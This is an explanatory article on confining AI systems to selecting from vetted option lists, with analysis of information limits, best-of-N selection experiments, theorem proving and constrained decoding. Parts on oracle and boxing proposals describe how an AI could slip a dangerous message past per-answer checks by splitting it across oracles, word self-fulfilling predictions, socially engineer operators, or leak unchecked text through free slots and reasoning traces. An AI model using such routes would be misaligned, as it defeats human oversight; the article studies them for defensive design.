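# How much useful work survives when AI systems may only select, never author

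## What does it mean for an AI to select and not to author?

A selector is an AI system that chooses every output from a set of options it did not write. This set is called its option list, and it may contain answers, passages or actions. For example, a program that sorts incoming letters into nine folders is a selector. An author is an AI system that composes its output, which may be new, as a chatbot does in ordinary use.

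AI safety researchers have discussed restrictions of this kind since at least 2011, mostly as a way to get some use out of a system that nobody fully trusts. A person can read the list of options beforehand and remove any that look dangerous or false, which is impossible with text the AI has yet to write. The drawback is that a selector can never give an answer that isn't on its list. How much this matters depends on the task. Sorting letters is unaffected, but a selector could give a proof of a new theorem only if somebody had already written it out.

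### How a language model produces text

Most of these systems are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. They process text in tokens, which are chunks as short as a character or as long as a word. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, and "red" in mid-sentence is a different token from "Red" at the start of a sentence. Each model has a fixed set of tokens, called its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares vocabularies of about 100,000 to about 250,000.

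A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a weight to every possible next token, and the surrounding software draws one of them, according to a workshop lesson from the Global AI Community. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

Many current models also write private text, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without a trace on a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the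 coffee bean. The trace consists of tokens, just as the answer does.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a command that sends an email. The model calls it by writing a short piece of text in a set format, which the surrounding software reads and carries out. An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, with much less human oversight than a chatbot gets. Agents therefore write a lot of text that users never see. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) breaks down the output of agents built on two model families, Gemma and Qwen. With reasoning on, 46 to 68% of Gemma's output tokens were reasoning, depending on the workload. With reasoning off, 88 to 98% were tool calls. A rule that covered only the agent's messages to its user would leave out nearly all of this text.

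### If every token is a choice, is every model a selector?

The definition of a selector is too broad if choosing tokens counts as selecting. A language model produces all its output, whether a "yes" or a novel, by choosing tokens from a vocabulary that its developer fixed in advance, so every language model would be a selector.

Whether an AI is selecting or authoring depends on what unit somebody wrote and checked in advance. A dot and a dash are enough to spell out any English text, but whoever supplies them has not written any of those texts, because the message lies in the order of the symbols, which the supplier leaves open. Checking the symbols individually doesn't check the messages they can form, either. A pharmacist could go through all 201,088 tokens and find nothing wrong with "double", "the" or "dose", without learning whether a customer will one day read "double the dose".

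Lengthening the list to hold whole replies does not save the token-level view, because a model that "picks" from such a list is doing exactly what a model does when it writes. OpenAI counts one or two sentences as roughly 30 tokens, and a vocabulary of 201,088 gives about 10^159 sequences of that length. These include every good short answer to every question and every short lie, but the overwhelming majority are gibberish. The list can be defined, but nobody has written it out or read it.

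An option counts only if, before the model chose it, someone or something else had put together the entire piece that reaches the reader or takes effect in the world. If a person or program has also checked it against a stated standard, it is a verified option. Whether a model is selecting or authoring can depend on the size of the piece. A model that copies paragraphs from a manual and arranges them in a new order selects the paragraphs but authors the resulting document.

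Engineers can turn an ordinary language model into a selector without retraining it. One method is constrained decoding, in which software blocks, at each step, every token that would break a set of rules for the output. If the output must be a whole number from 1 to 200, the software allows only tokens that can begin or continue such a number. It then looks up the text stored under that number. The model still generates tokens, but the reader receives only text that somebody else wrote.

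### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of proposals for confining very capable AI. Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 sealing such machines in and studying their outputs, and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008 an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world through its answers. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, considered oracles strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may come to depend on the machine.

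One response was to narrow the answers. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a confinement protocol in which the AI would get only questions that had two equally likely answers and that people could also answer without it. This leaves very little room for a hidden message, but it also seems to leave little worth asking. Armstrong's post *Confirmed Selective Oracle* allowed a small set of predetermined answers. In its example, the operators list 1,000 stocks and ask which will rise most in the coming year. The oracle names one stock and nothing else. A year later the operators enter that stock's rank, a number the oracle is designed to minimize. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, described the general form, a low-bandwidth oracle that must choose its answer from a list its operators have vetted.

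A short list is appealing partly because it removes the system's choice of wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the risk that a system rewarded for predictions that come true, and free to word them, will choose wording that brings them about. If the system must choose from a list that someone else wrote, it can give a self-fulfilling answer only if the list already contains one.

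A more everyday reason is plain error, which can happen without any scheming by the AI. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), between 21 and 43% of responses to patients were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5 and 13% were unsafe. Today's models may well have lower rates. But with the 43 million medical questions a month that the paper cites, a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers. A clinic that sends only replies its own staff have read can rule out false sentences, though not badly chosen ones.

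The proponents of these designs acknowledged their limits. Armstrong's *Contest*, which in 2019 offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, concedes that users can no longer ask whatever they like or talk at length with the system to clarify terms.

### How real designs differ

Selectors vary widely in safety, largely depending on who wrote the options they choose from. Staff may write the options specifically for the system, or the options may come from existing documents, as in extractive answering, where a system answers only with passages copied word for word from its sources. Another AI may also write them. The system that chooses then still counts as a selector, but the two systems together are an author, and if both are copies of one model, it is unclear whether the restriction adds any safety.

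Calling an option "verified" means little until one knows what it was checked against. Armstrong and O'Rourke's operators check only that no answer on their list could lead to the AI's escape. The names of 1,000 stocks presumably pass that test, even though 999 of them are wrong answers to the question. A pharmacist would check a list for medical accuracy and would probably not think about escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows systems engineering in using "verification" for justifying that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. For example, a reply can match the pharmacy's rulebook perfectly even though the rulebook is out of date.

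Lists also vary in length. A yes-or-no oracle has two options, while *Contest* describes a hypothetical funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. Longer lists have better coverage, meaning they contain an acceptable option for a larger share of tasks. They also take more work to check, and somewhere between 200 options and a million, a person has to leave the checking to a program.

If the system may choose more than once, the length of the list can understate how many messages it can send, because a reader combines the choices. Suppose, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, that operators are confident in the safety of any message up to 5 bits long, which allows 32 messages. They want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. The combined answers are not on the safe list, even though each half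 is. If the operators cannot confirm the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles can each deliver part of a dangerous message.

A free slot is a part of an otherwise fixed option that the model fills in itself. Free slots are easy to overlook in agents. A tool-gated agent can affect the world only through a fixed set of approved functions, but those functions may contain free slots. If one of them sends email, the address and body are usually free slots, and the agent can write anything in the body. Stricter designs, such as the action-selector pattern from computer security, confine the model to actions approved in advance.

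Finally, the model may write out its reasoning before it chooses. It seems more useful to define authoring by the text that leaves the system than by all the text the model writes, which would include this reasoning. The system remains a selector if the software deletes the reasoning trace after the choice is made and no person or other program ever reads it. But if a user can read the trace, or the system stores it as notes for its next task, unchecked text is getting out, however strict the option list may be.

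### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

In a made-up example, a pharmacy sets up an AI model to answer customers' messages. A pharmacist writes 200 replies and checks each against current prescribing guidance. The model reads the customer's message, reasons privately if it needs to, and outputs a number from 1 to 200, and the software sends the reply stored under that number. Reply 200 says that the assistant cannot help and that a pharmacist will call. Several others are questions, such as whether the customer takes any other medicines. These are worth including because the chatbots in the 2025 study of patients' questions almost always answered without first asking for more information.

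A pharmacy's AI assistant that can only send replies a pharmacist has already read is a selector, but it can still give a wrong answer. Suppose a customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache, and the model picks this reply: "Most adults can take these two together." The pharmacist wrote that about paracetamol and ibuprofen, and it is right for those two, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The pharmacist had checked the reply but could not check whether it fit every question. Naming the medicines in the reply would have helped, because the customer could then have seen that it answered a different question.

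Now the pharmacy adds slots to its replies. "Your order will be ready at ___" is harmless if the software copies the time from the order record, since the model then writes nothing. If the model chooses a medicine's name from a list of 3,000 products, one reply becomes 3,000, but they differ only in the name, so the pharmacist can still reason about them as a group. "Take ___ tablets, ___ times a day" is more dangerous if the model types in the numbers. The pharmacist has approved the rest of the reply but not the dose, and two wrong digits can kill somebody, so the size of a slot is a poor guide to its danger.

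Next, customers complain that the replies are curt, and the pharmacy allows the assistant to send several in a row. Two in a row gives 40,000 possible messages, and three gives 8 million. At ten seconds each, the pharmacist could read the pairs in about 111 hours, but the triples would take about eleven working years. Nobody will read them all, so the pharmacist is now trusting that replies that are safe separately are also safe together. Reply 31 shows why they might not be. When it follows a reply that begins "You asked about warfarin and ibuprofen", the mistake reads as clear and specific advice instead of an answer to some other question.

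The pharmacy could go on to cut the replies into phrases, so that the assistant can combine them more naturally, and then cut the phrases into words. The model would still be choosing from a list that somebody else supplied, but it would be chaining together more and smaller pieces, until the list was just a vocabulary. There is no sharp point at which selecting turns into authoring, but with each cut, the pharmacist has seen a smaller share of each message in one piece.

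Other changes turn the assistant into an author faster, and some of them look minor. If the pharmacy tells the model to pick an approved reply and "make it friendlier", every customer receives text that nobody has checked, and a friendlier version of a warning may well be weaker. Customers also receive unchecked text if the pharmacy shows them the model's reasoning underneath an approved reply. If the pharmacy lets the model answer in its own words, with the 200 replies only as background material, the assistant is fully an author. The pharmacist can still approve each message before it goes out, but that means reading every message, whereas the 200 replies needed reading only once and then again whenever the guidance changed.

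## How much can choosing from a list add, and what limits it?

One choice from a list of N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 options, so a choice among 1,000 carries just under 10 bits at most. The pharmacy assistant chooses from 200 approved replies, so it can contribute at most 7.6 bits per message, and only if it sends every reply equally often. If half of all customers got the reply that a pharmacist will call, and the other 199 replies were equally common, each choice would carry 4.8 bits on average.

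A page of English holds far more information. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Each letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but real text is much more predictable. Shannon had a person guess passages one character at a time and counted the guesses. In one passage, the person guessed 79 of 102 characters on the first try. Shannon estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who already knows the preceding 100.

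A 500-word page has about 2,750 characters, so at 1 bit per character it holds about 2,750 bits. One choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, the equivalent of ten characters. For a single choice to carry as much as the whole page, the list would need about 10^828 options.

Researchers now use language models as the guessers, and the estimate has held up fairly well. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, or about 1 bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports values within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but on ordinary web text the values kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. A page late in a long document may therefore hold well under 2,750 bits, though still far more than 10.

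Bits measure how much the selector contributes, which can differ greatly from how much the reader gets. A librarian who hands over one of two books contributes a single bit, but the reader gets a whole book. One bit can also be very valuable, such as when an engineer learns from it which of two bridge designs will collapse. The limit matters most when the reader needs something new, because nearly all the content of a selector's answer has to come from whoever wrote the list.

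### Coverage and selection accuracy

A selector succeeds at a task if its list contains an acceptable option and it picks one, so its success rate is coverage multiplied by selection accuracy. Suppose the pharmacy's 200 replies include an acceptable answer to 80% of messages, and the assistant picks an acceptable one for 90% of those. It then succeeds on 72% of messages. It fails on 20% because the list has no acceptable reply (a coverage failure) and on 8% because it picks an unacceptable reply when an acceptable one is available (a selection failure).

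These losses need different remedies. A better model could recover at most the 8 points, and the pharmacist would have to write more replies to recover any of the 20. But a longer list usually contains more near misses, which makes the choice harder. If 400 replies raised coverage to 90% and lowered selection accuracy to 85%, success would rise to 76.5%. If accuracy fell to 75%, success would be 67.5%, lower than with the original list, even though the pharmacist had done twice the work.

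Coverage can also fail for reasons unrelated to the length of the list. The rules on the output may forbid the right answer, or an agent may lack the tool the task requires.

### What the best of N options is worth

Many options differ in how good they are, rather than being simply right or wrong. Suppose their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the best of 100 about 2.5. There is no exact general formula for the best of N options, but √(2 ln N) standard deviations is an upper bound, and it grows very slowly as N increases.

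These figures assume that the selector ranks options by their true quality. A real selector ranks them by its own judgement, which may be only loosely related to quality. If judgement and quality have a correlation of ρ and both are normally distributed, an option rated s standard deviations above average is, on average, only ρ × s standard deviations above average in quality. The top-rated option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the selector overrated it. The expected gain from choosing is therefore ρ times the figure for a perfect selector.

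| Options | Bits in the choice | Gain with a perfect selector | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10 billion | 33.2 | 6.45 | 3.22 |

The gain from choosing is measured in standard deviations of the options' quality. A selector whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality needs ten billion options to match a perfect selector choosing from 1,000. With 100 options, it does about as well as a perfect selector with six. Once a list has a few dozen entries, improving the selector's judgement is usually a better use of effort than lengthening the list.

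The gain also depends on how much the options differ. If 1,000 drafts of an essay average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 5, the best will score about 76. With a standard deviation of 1, the best will score about 63, so even a perfect selector could gain only about 3 marks over the average.

The formula is probably optimistic for real selectors, because it assumes that very large errors of judgement are as rare as the bell curve implies. If a selector occasionally rates a terrible option as superb, a longer list makes the selector more likely to encounter such an option and choose it.

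### What chaining adds

A selector that can choose many times is much less limited. A chess player only picks from the few dozen moves that the rules allow, but the resulting game can be new. An agent that takes 20 steps, choosing each from 100 actions, has 100^20, or 10^40, possible sequences. That comes to 133 bits of information, about as much as two dozen words of English. The agent can do far more with those bits than it could say with them, because a single action might run a large program or order a shipment.

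Nobody can check 10^40 sequences one by one, because even a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Whoever approves the actions has to reason about whole groups of sequences instead. For example, if no action on the list can delete a file, and no combination of them can either, then no plan made from them will delete one. Ruling out the combinations is the hard part, because actions, like the pharmacy's replies, can be safe separately but not together. An agent that reads the payroll and then posts to the company's website could publish everyone's salary.

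Errors also compound along the chain. If all 20 choices have to be right and the agent gets each right 95% of the time, it completes 36% of its tasks. At 99% per choice, it completes 82%. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes will do better.

### Experiments with many candidates

The best measurements of coverage and selection come from systems in which a language model writes the list. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and then a vote, a second model or a checking program picks one answer. This is called repeated sampling, or best-of-N when the system picks the highest-scoring answer. These lists lack the safety of ones people have vetted, but each list is complete before the selector chooses, so researchers can count how often it contained a right answer and how often the selector picked it.

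Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. Their method, Weaver, combines the scores of 33 other models. It estimates how reliable each one is, largely from how they agree and disagree, and gives the reliable ones more weight. Weaver reached 87.7%, and a perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. The 91.9% may be partly luck, because three of the four sets are multiple-choice and 100 attempts can include the right letter by chance.

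Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used up to 10,000 answers per problem from a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 competition mathematics problems. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) aggregated 16 answers per problem. The table divides the outcomes into cases where no right answer was available, cases where the selector missed a right answer, and successes.

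| Experiment | No right answer on the list | Right answer missed | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, majority vote | 8.1% | 19.7% | 72.2% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver | 8.1% | 4.2% | 87.7% |
| Iyengar, majority vote | about 2% | about 55% | about 43% |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | 31.1% | 30.9% | 38.0% |

Most of the models that wrote these answers are old, and current ones would get many more of the problems right at the first attempt, so the split between the two kinds of failure is more informative than the totals. In the mathematics experiment, with thousands of candidates, almost all the remaining failures were failures to select a right answer that was on the list. In the geometry experiment the two kinds were about equally common, but the share of right answers missed grew from 22 to 31 percentage points as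 the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16.

Researchers call this shortfall the generation-verification gap, but they use the term in two ways. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as coverage minus success, so a large gap means that the selector often misses right answers in the set. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a positive gap means that a model picks the right answer from a set more often than it produces one in a single try, so a large gap is a reason to use selection. Weaver had a gap of 4.2 points by the first definition, and its selections beat a single try by 19.3 points.

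### Why selectors miss right answers

Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it works poorly on hard problems, where the model may reach the right answer only once or twice. When only one of the 16 geometry answers was right, the aggregation method picked it 4.9% of the time, and best-of-N scoring picked it 14.8% of the time. Aggregation did better than scoring when three or more answers were right.

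*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simple case to show why more sampling alone can't identify a bad action. A model proposes each of several actions equally often, and one of them is bad. However many samples the selector draws, it can't use them to tell the bad action from the others. To avoid it, the selector needs another source of information, such as running the code, testing it or checking a proof.

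An imperfect checker also limits success. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 20% of its attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Right answers that the checker accepts then make up 18% of all attempts, and wrong answers that it accepts make up 16%. A system that submits a random accepted answer can therefore be right at most 53% of the time (18/34), however many attempts the model makes. In Iyengar's general formula, success with N attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. In this example, success is 46% with 5 attempts and 52% with 10. With 10 attempts, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) is 89% and still rising.

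Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition questions, a third were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one changed success on MATH-500 by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

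A selector that works well on one subject may do badly on another. In Iyengar's tests, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, worse than a single call to one judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of GPQA questions, with a different version of Llama writing the answers. Anyone relying on a selector should probably measure it on their own tasks and candidate answers.

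This matters especially when the model that writes the candidates improves. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed a coding benchmark's standard tests, using a larger set of tests to identify the wrong ones. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. For checkers that give a score, this problem largely went away once the pass mark was adjusted to let through the same share of each model's right answers.

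The selector can be small, which is encouraging if we want a simple, well-understood system to make the final choice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the model writing the answers, to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, though they had to train it separately for each kind of task.

### When the list has no right answer

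More attempts raise coverage more slowly than the average success rate suggests, because attempts tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in Iyengar's mathematics set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than it would have if the two failed independently, because both struggled with largely the same problems.

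Software engineering provides an example of pure coverage failure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects. Iyengar compiled the results of 175 AI systems that had attempted all of them and found 26 problems that no system solved. Even a perfect selector choosing among all 175 attempts at each of these would have failed, so solving them would require someone to write something new.

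### Theorem proving as a test case

Mathematics is an unusually clean place to test selection because a program can check the result. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language and the program checks every step. Most proofs rely on lemmas, statements that somebody has already proved, and a large library of lemmas is a very long list of verified options. A selector can pick lemmas from the library, while an author can also write new terms and intermediate statements.

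*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) made an early case for letting models write. It suggested that a major weakness of automated provers, compared with people, was that they couldn't generate original mathematical terms. Its example is a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. One step uses the lemma that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal shows that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but B doesn't appear in it. The proof in the library uses 4 + 1 for B, which a program can hardly find mechanically.

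Choosing the right lemma still leaves the variable B unspecified. A list of ready-made terms would help only if it included 4 + 1.

Polu and Sutskever's system, GPT-f, wrote each proof step in full, including the terms that fill its slots. It proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, against 21.16% for the best earlier system. This is weaker evidence for writing over selecting than it looks, because the earlier system also generated terms, and GPT-f had the advantage of training on a large amount of general and mathematical text.

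Models that write proofs have been bad at finding lemmas. In *Thor* (2022), a language model's steps advanced the proof 28.2% of the time when they used no lemmas, but only 1.9% of the time when they did. A library contains too many lemmas for the model to memorize or take as input. One solution is to let the model write the steps and leave most of the lemma selection to another program. In *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025), the language model can name lemmas to use or avoid, but Isabelle's selection tool treats these only as hints, so naming a lemma that doesn't exist does less harm.

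LeanHammer, which Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, comes closer to pure selection. Its AI model compares the statement to be proved with a library of about 265,000 entries and passes on the 16 or 32 that seem most relevant, but writes nothing itself. Conventional search programs then try to build a proof from those entries. Choosing 32 entries from this library can carry about 460 bits, much more than picking a single option.

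Zhu and colleagues tested it on 500 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The search programs proved 16.9% of them without lemmas from the library and 33.3% with the model's picks, so selection roughly doubled the number of proofs. To see what a near-perfect selector would achieve, they also supplied the lemmas used in the human-written proofs, which raised the rate to 43.0%. This isn't a strict upper limit, since a theorem can have several proofs that use different lemmas. On theorems from six other projects, with the system's default settings, the averages were lower, at 14.9% without library lemmas, 20.7% with the model's picks and 26.1% with the lemmas from human-written proofs.

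Better selection might therefore have added about 10 points on Mathlib, but 57% of the theorems remained unproved even with the right lemmas. Some of these needed arithmetic or induction, which the search programs didn't support, and others were hard to translate into the form the programs use. Induction often requires coming up with a more general statement than the one being proved, and that statement may not be in any library.

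GPT-f's 56% and LeanHammer's 33% were measured on different libraries, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much writing adds. LeanHammer also uses much less compute. Its selection model has at most 82 million parameters, and it runs in under ten seconds on average. Zhu and colleagues see it as complementary to systems that write proofs, since those systems could use it to fill in small steps.

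The field has moved towards having AI systems write more of the proof. *CombiBench* (2025) traces the development from GPT-f, through systems that search for a proof step by step, to models such as Kimina-Prover that write the entire proof at once. In 2026, AI systems that write their own proofs settled several problems that had been open for decades, and proof assistants checked some of the results.

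## Does restricting the output harm the reasoning behind it?

Software that confines a model to a list of options does little harm to its reasoning if the model can reason in writing before it chooses. If the model has to choose at once, it can't reliably solve some problems, even when the only options are "yes" and "no". Much of the damage people have blamed on restricted output comes from prompts that ask a model to reason and fill in a form at the same time.

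### Masking, step by step

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has read a message and must output the number of an approved reply. The model gives a 40% probability to "117" as its next token, 20% to "31", 30% to "Sorry" and 10% to "The". Constrained decoding masks every token that breaks the rules, which means setting its probability to zero. That removes "Sorry" and "The" and leaves a total of 60%. The software then renormalizes the remaining probabilities, dividing each by 60% so that they add up to 100% again. "117" now has 67% and "31" has 33%. The software draws one of them and repeats the process for the next token.

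To do this, the software needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, point out that masking removes tokens that break a rule now, without considering where the permitted ones lead. Suppose the only permitted replies are "Yes" and "No record found". The model starts with "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 70% of the time, but after "No" it nearly always stops, and it continues with "record found" only 1% of the time. Without masking, it would write "Yes" 30% of the time and "No record found" 0.7% of the time. Masking permits both first words, but after "No" it permits only "record", so the system sends "No record found" 70% of the time, even though "Yes" was more than 40 times as likely without masking.

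Researchers have developed corrections for this, which mostly involve extra sampling. When the option list is short, it is simpler for the software to compute the model's probability for each complete option and choose among those.

### What a model can't work out in one pass

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that some models became less accurate when they had to answer in a set format. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gave a mathematical reason why this can happen.

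A language model produces each token by passing the text once through a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more work, but the layer does that work in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same. A model that may output only "yes" or "no" gets one pass through the layers, however many facts the question involves.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model in this position can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit of simple voting gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however large the problem is. Each gate takes in many yes-or-no signals and outputs "yes" if enough of them are "yes". The number of gates can grow with the problem's size, but no faster than some fixed power of that size. TC0 still includes multiplying two numbers of any length and sorting a list.

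A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve graph reachability in a single pass for maps of every size. The problem is to decide whether a driver can get from junction S to junction T on a map of one-way streets. The answer is a single word, but finding it seems to take a chain of steps that gets longer as the map grows. One method finds all pairs of junctions one street apart, then all pairs up to two apart, then four, then eight. Ten rounds of doubling cover routes of up to 1,024 streets, and a route of 1,025 needs an eleventh. A fixed number of layers can complete only a limited number of rounds, so this method fails when the route is long enough. The example illustrates the difficulty but doesn't prove it, because a cleverer method might need fewer rounds.

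The formal result rests on several assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers.
- The precision of its arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.
- The set of permitted outputs is finite.
- TC0 differs from NL, a class that contains it. NL consists of the problems that a computer with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly at each fork. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe they are different.

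Any option list is finite, so the theorem applies to selectors that answer without reasoning. A number from 1 to 200 takes at most a few tokens, so the model makes only a few passes through its fixed stack of layers, and the total number of stages is still fixed.

The theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit. It doesn't rule out a model that answers correctly for every map of up to 1,000 junctions, and we can't use it to predict the size at which a particular model will start to fail.

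Letting the model write before it answers removes the limit. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so each one adds another pass through the model's layers. On the street map, the model could list the junctions one street from S, add the junctions those lead to, and continue until T appeared or the list stopped growing. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any computation with a polynomial number of steps, some model of fixed depth can carry it out by writing one token per step and then give its answer in the required form. The reasoning has to get longer as the problem grows, so a cap of 50 words would bring the limit back. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but training may not produce it.

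The pharmacy's model could reason like this in private, and the software would mask only the number at the end.

Banerjee and colleagues built a program, also called CRANE, that works this way. The model writes freely until it produces a marker, such as "<<", that opens a formula. The software then masks the model's tokens until the formula closes, when free writing resumes. They tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems whose answers are formulas. The table gives averages over the nine models.

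| Method | Correct | Well-formed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, no mask | 27.0% | 85.9% |
| Answer at once, with mask | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| Reason first, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Reason first, mask only the formulas (CRANE) | 36.7% | 93.7% |

Models that answered immediately were less accurate because they did not reason first. Masking did them no harm on average. The experiment may understate the loss from skipping reasoning, because it cut off all nine models after 600 tokens, and some were reasoning models that often write thousands.

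### Why a mask on the answer can't make it worse

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) that masking an answer can't lower its expected accuracy, provided the rules permit the right answer and everything else stays the same. This seems at first to contradict all of the above.

Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and gives a probability of 0.4 to the right answer, 0.3 to wrong answers that the rules permit, and 0.3 to strings that the rules forbid. Without a mask, it is right 40% of the time. A mask removes the forbidden strings, so the right answer has 0.4 of the remaining 0.7 and accuracy rises to 57%. If the rules forbid the right answer, which is a coverage failure, accuracy falls to zero however well the model reasons.

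For an answer several tokens long, the accuracy with a mask is

p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where p is the probability of the right answer without the mask, T is its length in tokens, and each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step on the way to it. No Z can be greater than 1, so the division can't make p smaller. In the earlier example, every Z on the way to "Yes" is 1. If "Yes" is the right reply, the short-sighted mask leaves accuracy at 30%. That is no worse than before, but weighing complete replies would have raised it to 98%.

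The proof holds the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format fixed, and it counts any answer outside that format as wrong. That scoring rule can greatly affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to answer GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. It scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. The difference came from formatting rather than better arithmetic, since only 0.2% of the unmasked answers were in the exact form that the scoring accepted.

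The two theorems are compatible because they make different comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues compare a model that must answer immediately with one that may write out its reasoning first. Nguyen and colleagues compare answers given with and without a mask after the same reasoning. A mask that permits only "yes" or "no" from the first token causes a loss because it prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. The GSM-Symbolic averages are consistent with both results.

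### Constraints that help

Nguyen and colleagues sort constraints by what they remove. A format constraint fixes the layout, such as the brackets and quotation marks in JSON. A validity constraint also uses facts about the task to remove impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls how the model writes out its reasoning.

Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, a format constraint left its accuracy unchanged at 53.6%. Requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%, the largest gain of this kind in the study. In one example, a model correctly found the letters a, a, d and y but answered "aaday", and with the constraint it answered "aady".

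An option list is a very strict validity constraint, so it should help a selector in the same way, by catching slips between the reasoning and the answer. It can't help much if the reasoning is wrong.

Constraints on reasoning were less reliable. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

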